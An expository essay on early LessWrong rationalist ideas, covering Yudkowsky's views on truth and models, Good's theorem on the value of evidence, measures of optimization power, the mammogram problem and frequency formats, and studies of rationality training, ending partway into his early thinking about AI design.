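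A programmer can easily claim this link for a program that lacks it. They could name a variable "bridge queue", set it to 40 and announce that the program knows about the queue, even if the program has no camera. Yudkowsky warned that such a correspondence may exist mostly in the observer's mind. He thought usefulness was a more reliable test of a model because it is harder to cheat. The other three links all require the model to be useful for something.

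A predictive binding exists when the model predicts correctly. For example, at 8:00 the program forecasts that sixty cars will be waiting at 8:30, and at 8:30 the camera counts about sixty. The program can't make the forecast come true by altering its own memory, so a long run of correct forecasts is good evidence that the model matches the traffic.

With a decisive binding, the program can predict what would happen if the driver took each of several routes, and pick the one with the best result. It might calculate that she would arrive at 8.55 by the bridge, 9.10 by the ring road and 9.20 by the tunnel, and direct her to the bridge. To do this, it needs correct information even about the two routes she won't take. It also needs a goal, as the driver with the street map did.

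Now suppose the bridge is closed, so none of the three routes will get her there in time. A program with a manipulative binding can invent a plan that nobody gave it, by working backwards from the result. A train reaches the airport at 8.50. It leaves at 8.20 from a station on her side of the river, and the station has a car park, so she should drive there and take the train.

Yudkowsky separated the last two links because a system can test every option only when there are few of them. A journey through 20 junctions with three exits each has about 3.5 billion possible routes. The simplest way to avoid testing them all is to work backwards from the goal. Another is to try small changes and learn which ones bring the result closer to the goal. People use such methods all the time. A writer can choose every keystroke but can't directly choose to write well, so she has to find things that lead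 to good writing, such as spelling correctly and leaving out needless words.

In the plan with the train, getting to the station is worthwhile only because the program predicts that it leads to the airport. Yudkowsky thought that any intermediate step should be desirable only because of such a prediction, so a step loses its value when the prediction fails. Reaching the station usually leads to catching the train, but not if the driver gets there at 8.25. A result that would happen anyway also adds nothing to a step's value. If the driver will catch her flight by either of two roads, the flight gives her no reason to prefer one. Mistakes in a model therefore produce wrong intermediate goals as well as wrong forecasts. If the program has last year's timetable, it will send her to meet a train that no longer runs.

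Usefulness is also an imperfect test of truth. Yudkowsky imagined teaching an AI the concept of five by making it pass through a series of gates. At each gate, it must choose the group of five billiard balls over other groups. If there are two groups at each gate, an AI that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten gates in a row. But an AI that takes a fixed time to process each ball might succeed with a different concept, "things it takes about 20 milliseconds to understand". Yudkowsky compared this to an experiment that seemed to show that infants are sensitive to the number of objects in a small set. A later experiment showed that the infants were responding to the total length of the objects' outlines. Success shows that a model has picked up on something that goes with the right answer in the cases tried so far, but one has to vary the cases to find out what it is.

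### How a belief comes to match the world

In *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), Yudkowsky describes how someone comes to know that her shoelace is untied. Sunlight strikes the lace, and some of it reflects through her pupil onto her retina. A light-sensitive molecule there changes shape, which alters the electrical state of a cell. That cell passes the change along until another cell sends a nerve impulse towards the brain. The visual cortex builds a picture, and other areas recognise an untied shoelace in it. She now believes the lace is untied, even if she had expected it to be tied.

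The chain matters because a tied lace would have reflected the light differently and led to a different belief. Without such a chain, a belief could match the world only by luck. Nobody can draw an accurate map of a city at home with their eyes closed, imagining how they would like it to look.

A map may not match the territory if part of the process that produces it fails. Yudkowsky says in *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?* that if something is wrong with your eyes, your mental model of a room might contain a bookcase that isn't there, and you'll be disappointed when you go over to get a book. He counts the eyes and the brain's visual areas among the things that make maps, so on his account an animal without words can have an accurate or inaccurate map.

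Yudkowsky argues that we need separate words for belief and reality because what people expect can conflict with what happens to them. Someone who is convinced that he can fly may step off a cliff and expect to be safe, but something other than his belief determines what happens to him. One objection is that nobody can compare a belief with reality itself. If you judge that Jane's belief about the sky is true, you are comparing what you think she believes with what you believe about the sky, so calling a belief "true" might just be a way of favouring your own opinions. Yudkowsky accepts that we cannot make the comparison directly, but he denies that this conclusion follows, because beliefs can still fail in the way the man's does at the cliff.

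Psychologists test whether children can distinguish what someone believes from what is true with a story about two girls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children under four typically say that Sally will look in the box when she returns, because that is where the marble is. Older children choose the basket, because they keep track of where Sally thinks the marble is as well as where it really is.

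This explains why we need the words "belief" and "reality", but not why we also need "true". "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true" gives the same information as "Jane believes the sky is blue, and the sky is blue". Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works alone and never uses the word "true". Someone ships it to another continent, where it predicts a blue sky outside the window and detects a black one. It concludes that its memory assigned a high probability to daytime when it was really night, and it corrects the entry without needing a concept of truth.

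Without the concept of truth, the AI can't state general rules, such as that an accurate map of any city is more likely to get you to the airport on time. Another such rule is that true beliefs tend to make better predictions than false ones, so if we put more confidence in hypotheses that predict well, our beliefs should become more accurate over time. Anyone who wants to improve their methods of thinking needs rules like these. Yudkowsky compares the concept of truth to the concept of sitting. A cat can sit on a chair without the concept of sitting, but someone who wants to design a better chair needs it.

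Deflationist philosophers think the word "true" serves only to help us generalise. They could accept this argument, so it doesn't prove that truth is a relation between beliefs and the world. The shoelace example is better evidence for such a relation because it shows how the state of a brain can come to depend on the state of the lace.

Frank Ramsey, who called beliefs maps by which we steer, had connected truth to action more directly in *Facts and Propositions* (1927). He considered a chicken that stops eating a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences, and suggested that we could identify its belief that the caterpillars are poisonous with its avoidance of them. The avoidance is useful if the caterpillars really are poisonous, which is also what would make the belief true. On this view, the conditions that make a belief true also make the actions based on it succeed. In his 2002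 paper, Yudkowsky insisted that beliefs are useful because they are true, "not 'true' because they are useful".

Yudkowsky later gave an example of a claim he thinks is true although no experiment could check it. A particle of light heading into empty space will eventually be so far away that, because the universe is expanding, nothing could bring it back to us. He thinks the particle still exists even then. Whether it does could affect a decision, since nobody would send a colony ship that far if they thought the ship would vanish on the way.

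An accurate map can also lack the information its user needs. In *Belief*, Weatherson (2024) develops Ramsey's comparison with the example of the Melways, a street directory that most Melbourne drivers kept in their cars when he was growing up. It would have been a poor guide for a hike because it left out many trails and showed almost nothing about hills. Weatherson concludes that which map you should steer by depends on what you are doing. He uses simple supply-and-demand graphs when he reads about a minimum price for alcohol in the newspaper, but he thinks they are too simple to predict the effects of a change in the minimum wage. More accuracy helps someone make a decision only if it could change their choice.

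### What evidence is worth

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should make new observations when they could act on the probabilities they already have. The British statistician I. J. Good answered in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He proved that evidence that takes no resources to gather never lowers the expected utility of a person who updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best available action. Ramsey had reached a similar result in notes first published in 1990.

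The proof is short. Let e stand for any one of the ways the evidence could turn out. Then:

maxₐ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ≤ Σ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e)

EU(a | e) is the expected utility of action a if the evidence turns out to be e, and maxₐ means "the value for the best action". The left side is the expected utility of choosing before seeing the evidence, when she must pick one action for every possible e. The right side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing. Whatever she sees, someone who looks first can still take the action she would have chosen without looking, so she can't expect to do worse. She can expect to do better if at least one possible result would make her prefer a different action.

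A driver can choose between two routes to her destination. Route A crosses a bridge that is open half the time, and takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed. Route B avoids the bridge and always takes 35 minutes. If she wants to keep her average journey as short as possible and has no report about the bridge, she should take route B, because route A averages 40 minutes.

Now suppose a radio station reports every morning on whether the bridge is open, and is right 80 percent of the time whether it is open or closed. After a report that the bridge is open, she should be 80 percent confident that it is, by Bayes' rule. Route A then averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60, or 28 minutes, so she takes it. After a report that the bridge is closed, route A averages 52 minutes, so she takes route B. She hears each report on half of all mornings, so her average is (28 + 35) / 2, or 31.5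 minutes. With a perfect report, she would take 20 minutes on half of the mornings and 35 on the others, an average of 27.5.

On one morning in ten, she follows the 80 percent report to a closed bridge and loses 25 minutes. On four mornings in ten, she follows it over an open bridge and saves 15 minutes, which more than makes up for the losses. Good's theorem allows for the bad mornings because it is about averages.

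Some reports are too inaccurate to help her. If the station is right only 60 percent of the time, route A still averages 36 minutes after a report that the bridge is open, so she should take route B whatever she hears. Reports start to help when their accuracy rises above 62.5 percent, the point at which the two routes have the same average time.

A driver who is falsely certain that the bridge is always open takes route A every day, expecting a 20-minute journey, and averages 40 minutes. Radio reports can't change her mind, because under Bayes' rule a prior probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever the evidence. A driver who is falsely certain that the bridge is always closed takes route B and averages 35 minutes, the same as a driver with no report. Her mistake doesn't lengthen her average journey until there is a report good enough to act on. Some people argue that false beliefs can even be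 beneficial.

Good's result depends on several assumptions:

- **The evidence is free.** The 80 percent report saves the driver 3.5 minutes on average, so if she had to wait five minutes to hear it, she would do better to set off at once.
- **She will use the evidence properly.** She has to update by Bayes' rule, choose the best action afterwards, and expect in advance that she will do both.
- **Looking leaves the choice unchanged.** The same routes have to remain available, with the same journey times. If thousands of other drivers hear the report and head for the bridge, route A will no longer take 20 minutes.
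- **She doesn't mind knowing.** Someone who enjoys suspense may be worse off for learning how a novel ends, even though the information is free.

The proof also measures the benefit by the person's own probabilities. It shows that she should expect to gain from the evidence, but whether she actually gains depends on how well those probabilities fit the world. Suppose she treats the 60 percent report as infallible. She then takes route A whenever the station reports that the bridge is open, and averages 36 minutes on those mornings and 35 on the others. Her overall average is 35.5 minutes, slightly longer than without a radio. To benefit from evidence, she needs a fairly accurate idea of how reliable it is, which is one reason the rationalists cared so much about degrees of confidence.

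### Intelligence as optimization

The driver has one goal and two routes to it. Yudkowsky also wanted a general way to describe how good a system is at reaching its goals, whatever they are and however the system works inside.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know what moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make in a game against an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". He can only guess the move that looks strongest to him, and in any given position he would make the same guess for either player. His belief that Kasparov is more skilled therefore doesn't help him predict individual moves.

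Yudkowsky expects Kasparov to win the chess game against Mr. G because he knows that Kasparov wants to win and is better than Mr. G at finding moves that lead to a win. Anyone who could predict every move Kasparov would make could play as well as he does, so a weaker player cannot predict them all, but he can still be confident about how the game will end.

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* compared Kasparov with a pinball machine. If you know the chances that the ball will bounce left or right at each point, you can work out that it will end up at the bottom. The reader argued that probabilities for each of Kasparov's choices would not be enough to predict the result of his game, because you also have to know that he is trying to win. Exact probabilities for both players' moves in every position would in fact determine the chances of each result. But a weak player predicting Kasparov's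 moves estimates the probabilities using his own poor judgement of chess, so knowing Kasparov's goal gives him information that his estimates don't.

Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and work out what share they make up of the total. The smaller the share, the greater the optimization power:

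optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

The answer is in bits, and each extra bit halves the share. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the shares can be tiny. For example, you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

The AI that has to pass ten gates, with two options at each, faces 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of right and wrong choices. If it wants to pass as many gates as possible, no other sequence is as good as the one that passes all ten, so that sequence scores log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Ten sequences pass exactly nine gates, so 11 are at least that good, and passing nine scores about 6.5 bits. Passing five scores only about 0.7 bits, because well over half of all sequences are at least as good.

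An AI that guesses will score 10 bits once in 1,024 attempts on average. To do it reliably, it needs a model that identifies the right group of balls. If its model is right at 90 percent of gates, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass all ten about 35 percent of the time. Small errors matter more when a goal depends on a long series of choices.

The formula doesn't include a model, however. It applies equally well to natural selection, which has no foresight, so a high score doesn't show that a system predicts anything. Still, some theorists have tried to prove that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a model.

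Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimization power, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which summarises his post of 28 October 2008, explains efficiency as optimization power divided by the resources needed, or by the amount of optimization that had already gone into the system. One reader asked how optimization power differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since you can buy a phone that clever engineers designed instead of designing one yourself.

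If one AI passes the ten gates after a second of computing and another needs a year, the first is more efficient. If a programmer who knows the answers types them in, the program still scores 10 bits, but the programmer did most of the work of finding the answers. The same is partly true of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers had to design it only once, and it then searched for good moves in every game.

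"Cross-domain" means that the system can reach goals in many different areas. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone at chess but couldn't plan a journey to the airport, while Kasparov could do both. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky cites a catalogue of 71 definitions of intelligence compiled by the AI researcher Shane Legg. One, by Legg and Marcus Hutter, similarly describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Another, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is about making the best use of limited resources, including time.

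Efficiency is hard to express as a single number. Bits per second, bits per unit of energy and bits per dollar could rank the same two systems differently, and it isn't obvious how to compare a second of computing with the years of work that went into a program.

### How to count the outcomes

Even the number of bits depends on how we define the possible outcomes. The AI scored 10 bits for passing all ten gates when we counted each sequence of right and wrong choices as a separate outcome. If we count only how many gates it passed, there are 11 possible outcomes, from zero to ten, and the same performance scores log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

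The obvious reply is that the 11 outcomes are not equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post that reviews several proposals, therefore restates the formula with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action:

optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

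If the default is to choose at random, passing all ten gates has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and scores 10 bits, however we list the outcomes. But the score does depend on the default. Suppose the right group of balls is always the nearer one, and an object drifting aimlessly would bump into it nine times out of ten. That object would pass all ten gates about 35 percent of the time, so the same success would score only 1.5 bits.

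The right default is often unclear for real problems. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what it means to say that finding a solution would take "a million random tries", which the usual formula converts to 19.9 bits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default is essentially the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. To reflect this in the score, we have to know how likely a taco is to turn up in each place without any effort, which is close to what we were trying to measure.

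The same commenter imagined two buttons side by side. One produces the best possible world for the person who presses it, and the other produces a taco. By a simple count of outcomes, pressing the first shows vastly more optimization power, although both are equally easy to press. Dividing by the resources used doesn't help, because the two presses take the same effort. A default distribution would help only if it reflected that someone had already put the first button within reach.

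Another problem is that the ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. The 2023 post tries to correct this by using utilities, but finds a serious flaw in one natural version. Adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the score as low as you like.

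Yudkowsky also wanted to use the measure as evidence of an optimizer, since an outcome that would be very surprising without one is a reason to think there is one. But any string of 30 coin tosses would score 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky answers that you have to learn what the mind wants from some of the evidence and then use this to predict the rest. Assuming a mind is justified only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the added complexity, so the simpler description of a coin that always comes up heads is that it does so, without adding that it wants to.

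A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* correctly pointed out a gap in the argument that a surprisingly good result is evidence of an optimizer. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing so well by luck is only 1 in 1,024. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the result both with and without an optimizer, and the measure supplies only part of the probability without one.

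Legg and Hutter face a similar difficulty with environments, because they average an agent's success over many possible environments and have to decide how much weight each one gets. Hibbard (2008) showed that their measure is biased unless they restrict the type of abstract computer used to define it. He also proved a "no free lunch" result for a simplified version of the measure. In results of this kind, every agent gets the same average score if all environments count equally, because whatever helps an agent in one environment hurts it in another. A measure of general intelligence therefore has to give more weight to some environments, presumably those that resemble our world.

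For a given ranking of outcomes, a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one, whatever default we use. Passing ten gates always scores at least as high as passing nine, and a win for Kasparov at least as high as a draw. The default does affect how large the difference is, and whether passing ten gates scores higher than a win at chess.

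## What early rationalists concluded about human reasoning

The early rationalists were more interested in the processes that repeatedly give people the same kind of false belief than in single false beliefs, such as a driver's mistaken certainty that a bridge is open. If thinking is an algorithm, someone who finds a faulty step in it can guard against every error that step causes. The rationalists concluded that people could train themselves to reason better. LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* condenses one of Yudkowsky's earliest posts, from 2006, to the claim that rationality is "the martial art of the mind".

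### Biases as faults in an algorithm

The rationalists used "bias" to mean a systematic error. Suppose two drivers are both bad at judging how long a journey will take. One guesses too high as often as too low, and no simple adjustment will help him. The other always guesses 20 percent too low, so she can add a quarter to every guess and be right each time, without changing how her brain produces the guesses.

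In *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws*, Yudkowsky argues that humans, unlike mice, can correct for errors in their own perception. A mouse sees with its visual cortex but doesn't know that it has one, so it can't allow for optical illusions. A person looking at a strange image can work out that part of what she sees comes from her own visual system. Yudkowsky compares the human brain to a flawed lens that can see its own flaws. He thinks science began in the same way, when people asked which procedures make beliefs match the world and why repeating an experiment is one of them.

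Yudkowsky once asked the members of an online chatroom whether they expected a nuclear war in the next 20 years. One man expected no nuclear war for 100 years, because none of the countries involved was interested in one at the time. When Yudkowsky asked why that should hold for a century, the man answered, "Pure hope." People believe a shoelace is untied because they see that it is, but hope would have produced the same forecast whether or not a war was coming. Someone who notices this can trust the forecast less. Hopeful people might work harder, which would strengthen the economy and make war a little less likely, but Yudkowsky answers that this effect is far too small to justify such a large change in belief.

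One reader commented that the lens perhaps sees only parts of itself, and only some of its flaws. This is a real limit, because people have to look for faults in their thinking with the same brain that has them. To correct a fault, they also need to know how large it is. If the second driver's guesses were only 5 percent too low, adding a quarter would make them 19 percent too high, and she would have done better to leave them alone.

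Another reader thought the argument was circular, since we know how eyes and brains work only by reasoning about them. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing deliberate rationality. Eyes give mice and people fairly reliable beliefs whether or not anyone understands eyes, so reflection can start from those beliefs.

### "Rationalists should win"

We need a standard to judge whether a step in reasoning is faulty. Yudkowsky's LessWrong essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* gives two, one of which is probability theory, the standard for epistemic rationality. In one experiment, people thought it more probable that Bill was an accountant who played jazz than that Bill played jazz. This can't be right, whatever Bill is like, because accountants who play jazz are included among the people who play jazz.

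Decision theory is the standard for instrumental rationality, which Yudkowsky sometimes calls winning. He doesn't mean winning at other people's expense, because most people's values include the welfare of others.

The slogan "rationalists should win" means that a method can't be rational if it predictably leaves its users worse off. Newcomb's problem is a standard test case. A very reliable predictor shows you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theory, which counts only what your choice can bring about, recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. People who follow this advice usually leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky suggests that someone who objects to this advice should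 say she would rather have the million instead of arguing over the word "rational".

On most real problems, nobody can carry out the full calculations of either theory. According to Yudkowsky, this is why LessWrong is a whole site and not "a single page that simply states the formal axioms". People have to approximate, and a simple rule sometimes does better than an elaborate model. The two kinds of rationality could also conflict if some false beliefs about oneself turned out to be useful.

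### The mammogram problem

Yudkowsky's best-known lesson in approximating the theory is *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’s Theorem*, which opens with a problem that doctors often face. One percent of women aged forty who go for routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, gives a positive result for 80 percent of the women who have cancer, and also for 9.6 percent of those who don't. A woman of this age has a positive mammogram, and her doctor has to say how likely it is that she has cancer. By Bayes' rule:

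P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

The reason is easier to see in a group of 10,000 women. Of these, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. The other 9,900 don't have cancer, but about 950 of them test positive too. That makes about 1,030 women with positive results, of whom only 80 have cancer. A positive result makes cancer almost eight times as likely as before, but there are so many healthy women that the false alarms still greatly outnumber the real cases.

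Most people's answers are far too high. David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability between 70 and 80 percent. Yudkowsky thinks the usual mistake is to replace the original 1 percent with the 80 percent chance that a woman with cancer tests positive. He compares this to telling seven-year-olds that eighteen people get on a bus, then seven more, and asking how old the driver is. Many say twenty-five. They know they are supposed to do something with the numbers, but they haven't connected the procedure to the question.

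This procedure produces a larger error when the disease is rarer. If only one woman in a million had the disease, and the test detected 80 percent of cases but also came back positive for 10 percent of healthy women, a positive result would raise the probability of disease to about eight in a million, while anyone who answered with the detection rate would still say 80 percent.

### Why counts are easier than percentages

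By the 1970s, many psychologists had concluded from such results that people don't reason by Bayes' rule. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who founded the research on heuristics and biases, wrote that man "is not Bayesian at all". In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) objected that you can't tell whether a mind has an algorithm unless you know what form of input the algorithm takes. A calculator that produces garbage when given Roman numerals may still be able to multiply. Marr had made a similar point about notation, using the example of a cash register.

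They suggested that human minds evolved to work with counts of things people had seen, since percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century. Their example is an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of the 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the 990 healthy people. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only two of these numbers:

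P(disease | symptom) = 8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8%

She doesn't have to remember that the disease is rare, because her counts already reflect it. If the disease had been more common, she would have seen more than eight people with both the disease and the symptom. A medical student working from textbook percentages has to multiply by the disease's base rate to account for its rarity.

To test this, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage paid 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule, to work on 15 problems, including the mammogram problem. Each problem came in four versions, two using probabilities and two using counts. One version in each pair was short, giving only the two numbers needed for the final division. Every student saw each problem twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with counts. An answer counted as Bayesian only if it was correct to the nearest percentage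 point and the student's written working showed a Bayesian method.

When the standard version used probabilities, 16 percent of answers met this test, compared with 46 percent when it used counts. For the short version, the figures were 28 and 50 percent.

The written working also showed which other algorithms the students used. These are the commonest that they applied to the standard version with probabilities, and the answer that each would give to the mammogram problem:

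| Method | Answer for the mammogram | Times used, out of 433 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, including shortcuts | 7.8% | 69 |
| Detection rate alone | 80% | 67 |
| Share of all women who have cancer and test positive | 0.8% | 39 |
| Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | 70.4% | 30 |

Two of these wrong methods give answers of 70.4 and 80 percent, the two ends of the range that Eddy's physicians chose from. Eddy's figures don't show how the physicians reached their answers, but the match suggests that they were running definite but mistaken algorithms rather than guessing.

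In a second study, 15 students at the University of Konstanz each did 72 tasks. In half of the tasks the numbers were probabilities for a single person, and in the other half they were percentages of a group. The students produced Bayesian solutions about equally often in both halves, 66 times with the probabilities and 60 times with the percentages, out of 540 attempts at each. So just mentioning groups of people doesn't help. The numbers have to be counts from one group that the solver divides up.

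Yudkowsky presents the 46 percent as a result for doctors, but the participants in the 1995 study were students. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) later gave physicians four diagnostic tasks and, by coincidence, got the same figure when the tasks used counts.

Counts also make the arithmetic easier, so these results don't prove that everyone has a hidden Bayesian algorithm that only counts can trigger. In the short version of the mammogram problem, the students read that 103 of every 1,000 women test positive and that 8 of every 1,000 have cancer and test positive, so they only had to divide 8 by 103. Psychologists still disagree about whether counts help because of how the brain evolved or because they make it clear that one group is part of another. On either view, a wrong answer to a question about percentages is weak evidence that the person lacks the right algorithm.

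The rationalists also drew a practical correction from this finding. *Reasoning with frequencies vs. reasoning with probabilities*, a LessWrong post, recommends translating probabilities into frequencies as a "quick fix". The frequencies have to come from a single group, such as 10,000 women. Yudkowsky also gives a version in which 800 out of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, as do 96 out of 1,000 without it. This version uses a separate group of 1,000 for each count, which hides how rare cancer is, and he says that doctors do only somewhat better with it than with probabilities. Even with the best wording, about half of the people in these studies got the answer wrong, which Yudkowsky thought was not good enough for real doctors and patients.

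### Can people learn to be less biased?

Rewriting a problem helps only someone who notices that it needs rewriting. The rationalists hoped that people could learn to notice such things, and researchers have now run many trials of training with that aim. The broadest evidence comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), which combined 54 randomised trials involving nearly 11,000 students. The training included games, online simulations, videos, classroom teaching and group discussions. Briefly's summary of the review, *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?*, describes the average improvement as small but significant.

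The trials assigned students to training at random, so the training probably caused the improvement. According to the University of Queensland (2025), training that covered a range of biases helped most. One of the researchers said that people tend to remember only the times they were right, and could become more accurate with proper feedback. But the trials tested students, and Swaryandini and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether the gains carry over to real-life decisions.

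### Does training bring success?

LessWrong's members had argued since the site's first weeks about whether rationality helps in real life. In *Extreme Rationality*, Scott Alexander (2009) accepted that an ordinary intelligent person does much better than a completely irrational one, but he doubted that the special techniques of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong added much more. He had gained a great deal of clarity from these techniques, but doubted that they did much to bring people money, status, popularity or scientific discoveries.

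Alexander's evidence was informal. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, had asked readers to list the good effects of rationality on their lives. Only a handful replied, and most of the benefits they listed were not very practical. Anna Salamon, who did report impressive gains, was surprised that so few replied, because coincidence and the placebo effect alone should have produced more success stories. Alexander also saw no sign that successful people in history had formally studied rationality. This argument is weak because hardly anyone has ever done so, and few successful people would have even if it helped a lot. Answering the mammogram problem with the detection rate is the same mistake. A better test is to look at how people who did study rationality fared. Alexander does this with the followers of Alfred Korzybski, who coined the saying that the map is not the territory, and finds that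 they didn't produce an unusual number of geniuses.

Alexander guessed that the correlation between advanced rationality and success was nearer to 0.1 than to 1. At 0.1, a person who was better at these techniques than 84 percent of people would on average be more successful than only about 54 percent. He gave several reasons why it might be so low:

- **Weak will.** A good decision is useless to someone who doesn't carry it out. If willpower is what people are short of, more rationality won't help them, just as adding more of one chemical does nothing once the other has run out.
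- **Good instincts.** People who reason wildly about politics or religion can be quite careful about business. A pool player doesn't solve equations before a shot, and studying calculus wouldn't improve his aim.
- **Everything else.** Success also depends on height, social skills, intelligence and even clothes.

He proposed that readers count their conscious decisions for a while, noting how often they used an advanced technique and whether they then did what they had decided. When he tried this for a few days, he almost never used such a technique, and when he did, he often didn't follow through. He admitted that the experiment was very poorly controlled.

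The first reply to Alexander's post listed mistakes that intelligent people make all the time. They train for years for a job without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get it. They try to persuade others by explaining what they themselves want. They drive too close to the car in front to save half a second, and stay out of the sea because of sharks. Alexander's answer, in the post itself, is that people can know to pay attention to such things through ordinary good sense. But if so many sensible people neglect them, there may still be something useful to teach.

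Alexander reports that Yudkowsky disagreed with him and counted overcoming weakness of will as part of the art of rationality, just as a martial art includes kicking as well as punching. Yudkowsky was right by his own definition of instrumental rationality, which includes anything that systematically helps people achieve their values. But that definition also makes it trivially true that rationality brings success, so no one can learn from it whether a particular course will bring success.

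The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that Salamon later helped to found, ran four-day workshops that covered planning, motivation and emotions as well as beliefs. Dan Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* reported the center's own follow-up of people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015. Of the 196 who filled in a survey beforehand, 135 filled in another about a year later. There was no control group, because the center would have had to find people who wanted to attend and make them wait a year.

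Keys measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores differ. Happiness rose by 0.19, satisfaction with work by 0.36 and conscientiousness by 0.24. The largest rise, 0.45, was in how regularly people said they used good methods on their projects, such as thinking ahead about obstacles. Participants also said they found a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before.

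All of these results are self-reported. Keys warns that the workshop taught participants to value planning for obstacles, so some may have learned which answer sounds best. He also checked whether participants would have improved anyway. Older participants scored no higher overall than younger ones before the workshop, and those who waited longer for the second survey had not improved more, so steady personal growth is an unlikely explanation. A randomised trial the center ran in 2012 had also found gains in emotional stability and in participants' confidence that they could handle problems, but it measured many outcomes in few people, which makes chance findings more likely.

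The survey also tested reasoning directly. In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell. Of those who got the puzzle before the workshop, 34 percent answered correctly, compared with 43 percent of a separate group who got it afterwards. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance. Participants showed no clear sign of three other biases to begin with, so the survey could not have detected an improvement on those.

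Participants' income, the measure closest to what Alexander meant by success, rose by 0.05 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change. The true rise could be as large as about 0.15, and a year may be too short for better decisions to affect what someone earns. Participants' working hours didn't change. But they said they felt like doing what they were doing for 63 percent of their working time, up from 56 percent, which is some progress on the problem that Alexander thought was holding people back.

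## What early rationalists concluded about artificial intelligence

In his first post on Overcoming Bias, which Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that building an AI is in most ways far harder than learning to reason well. But the learner has a difficulty of her own. A workshop can teach her to use her brain differently, but she can't redesign it, so she has to apply the right mental skills at the right moment with the brain she already has.

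Yudkowsky treated human rationality and AI design as one subject because both need a theory of which processes lead to accurate beliefs and good choices. His practical reason was that he expected an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the improved design to make further improvements. He wanted to know which biases stop people from foreseeing and preparing for such upheavals. He called research on making an AI's preferences match those of humans "Friendly AI", and he thought intelligence alone would not ensure that match.

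### Physics envy

In his 2002 paper on how to build a general AI, Yudkowsky argued that the builder would need many ideas. He thought that intelligence came from many specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of the body. Removing a person's heart doesn't just make them slightly less efficient, because the other organs depend on it. He blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence.

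He called this search "physics envy". Physicists win Nobel Prizes for discovering a hidden layer of reality and explaining what it does. AI researchers already know their bottom layer, which is ones and zeros, but they have to work out what to build from it. Someone who knows that a bicycle is made of atoms still doesn't know which atoms to use or where to put them.

Yudkowsky argued that AI projects kept picking one feature of the mind, such as logical deduction or the fact that neurons work in parallel, and expecting the rest to follow. In his view, when a project disappointed, researchers treated it as a refuted theory and didn't salvage its parts. EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat, could modify its own rules of thumb, and Yudkowsky was surprised that almost no later program reused the technique. The tools that did spread, including search trees and neural networks, could be used without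 first designing other parts of a mind, such as memory or vision.

He granted that neural networks could learn to solve a wide range of problems, provided that small changes led gradually towards a solution at a rate the available computing power could handle. He denied that this made them generally intelligent. He didn't consider how much the range of problems might grow with more computing power.

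His alternative had five levels, each built on the one before:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code, or nerve cells in a person | The basic machinery | A neuron firing |
| Sensory modalities | Systems such as vision that process raw information | Detecting an edge |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns learned from experience | "Bridge" |
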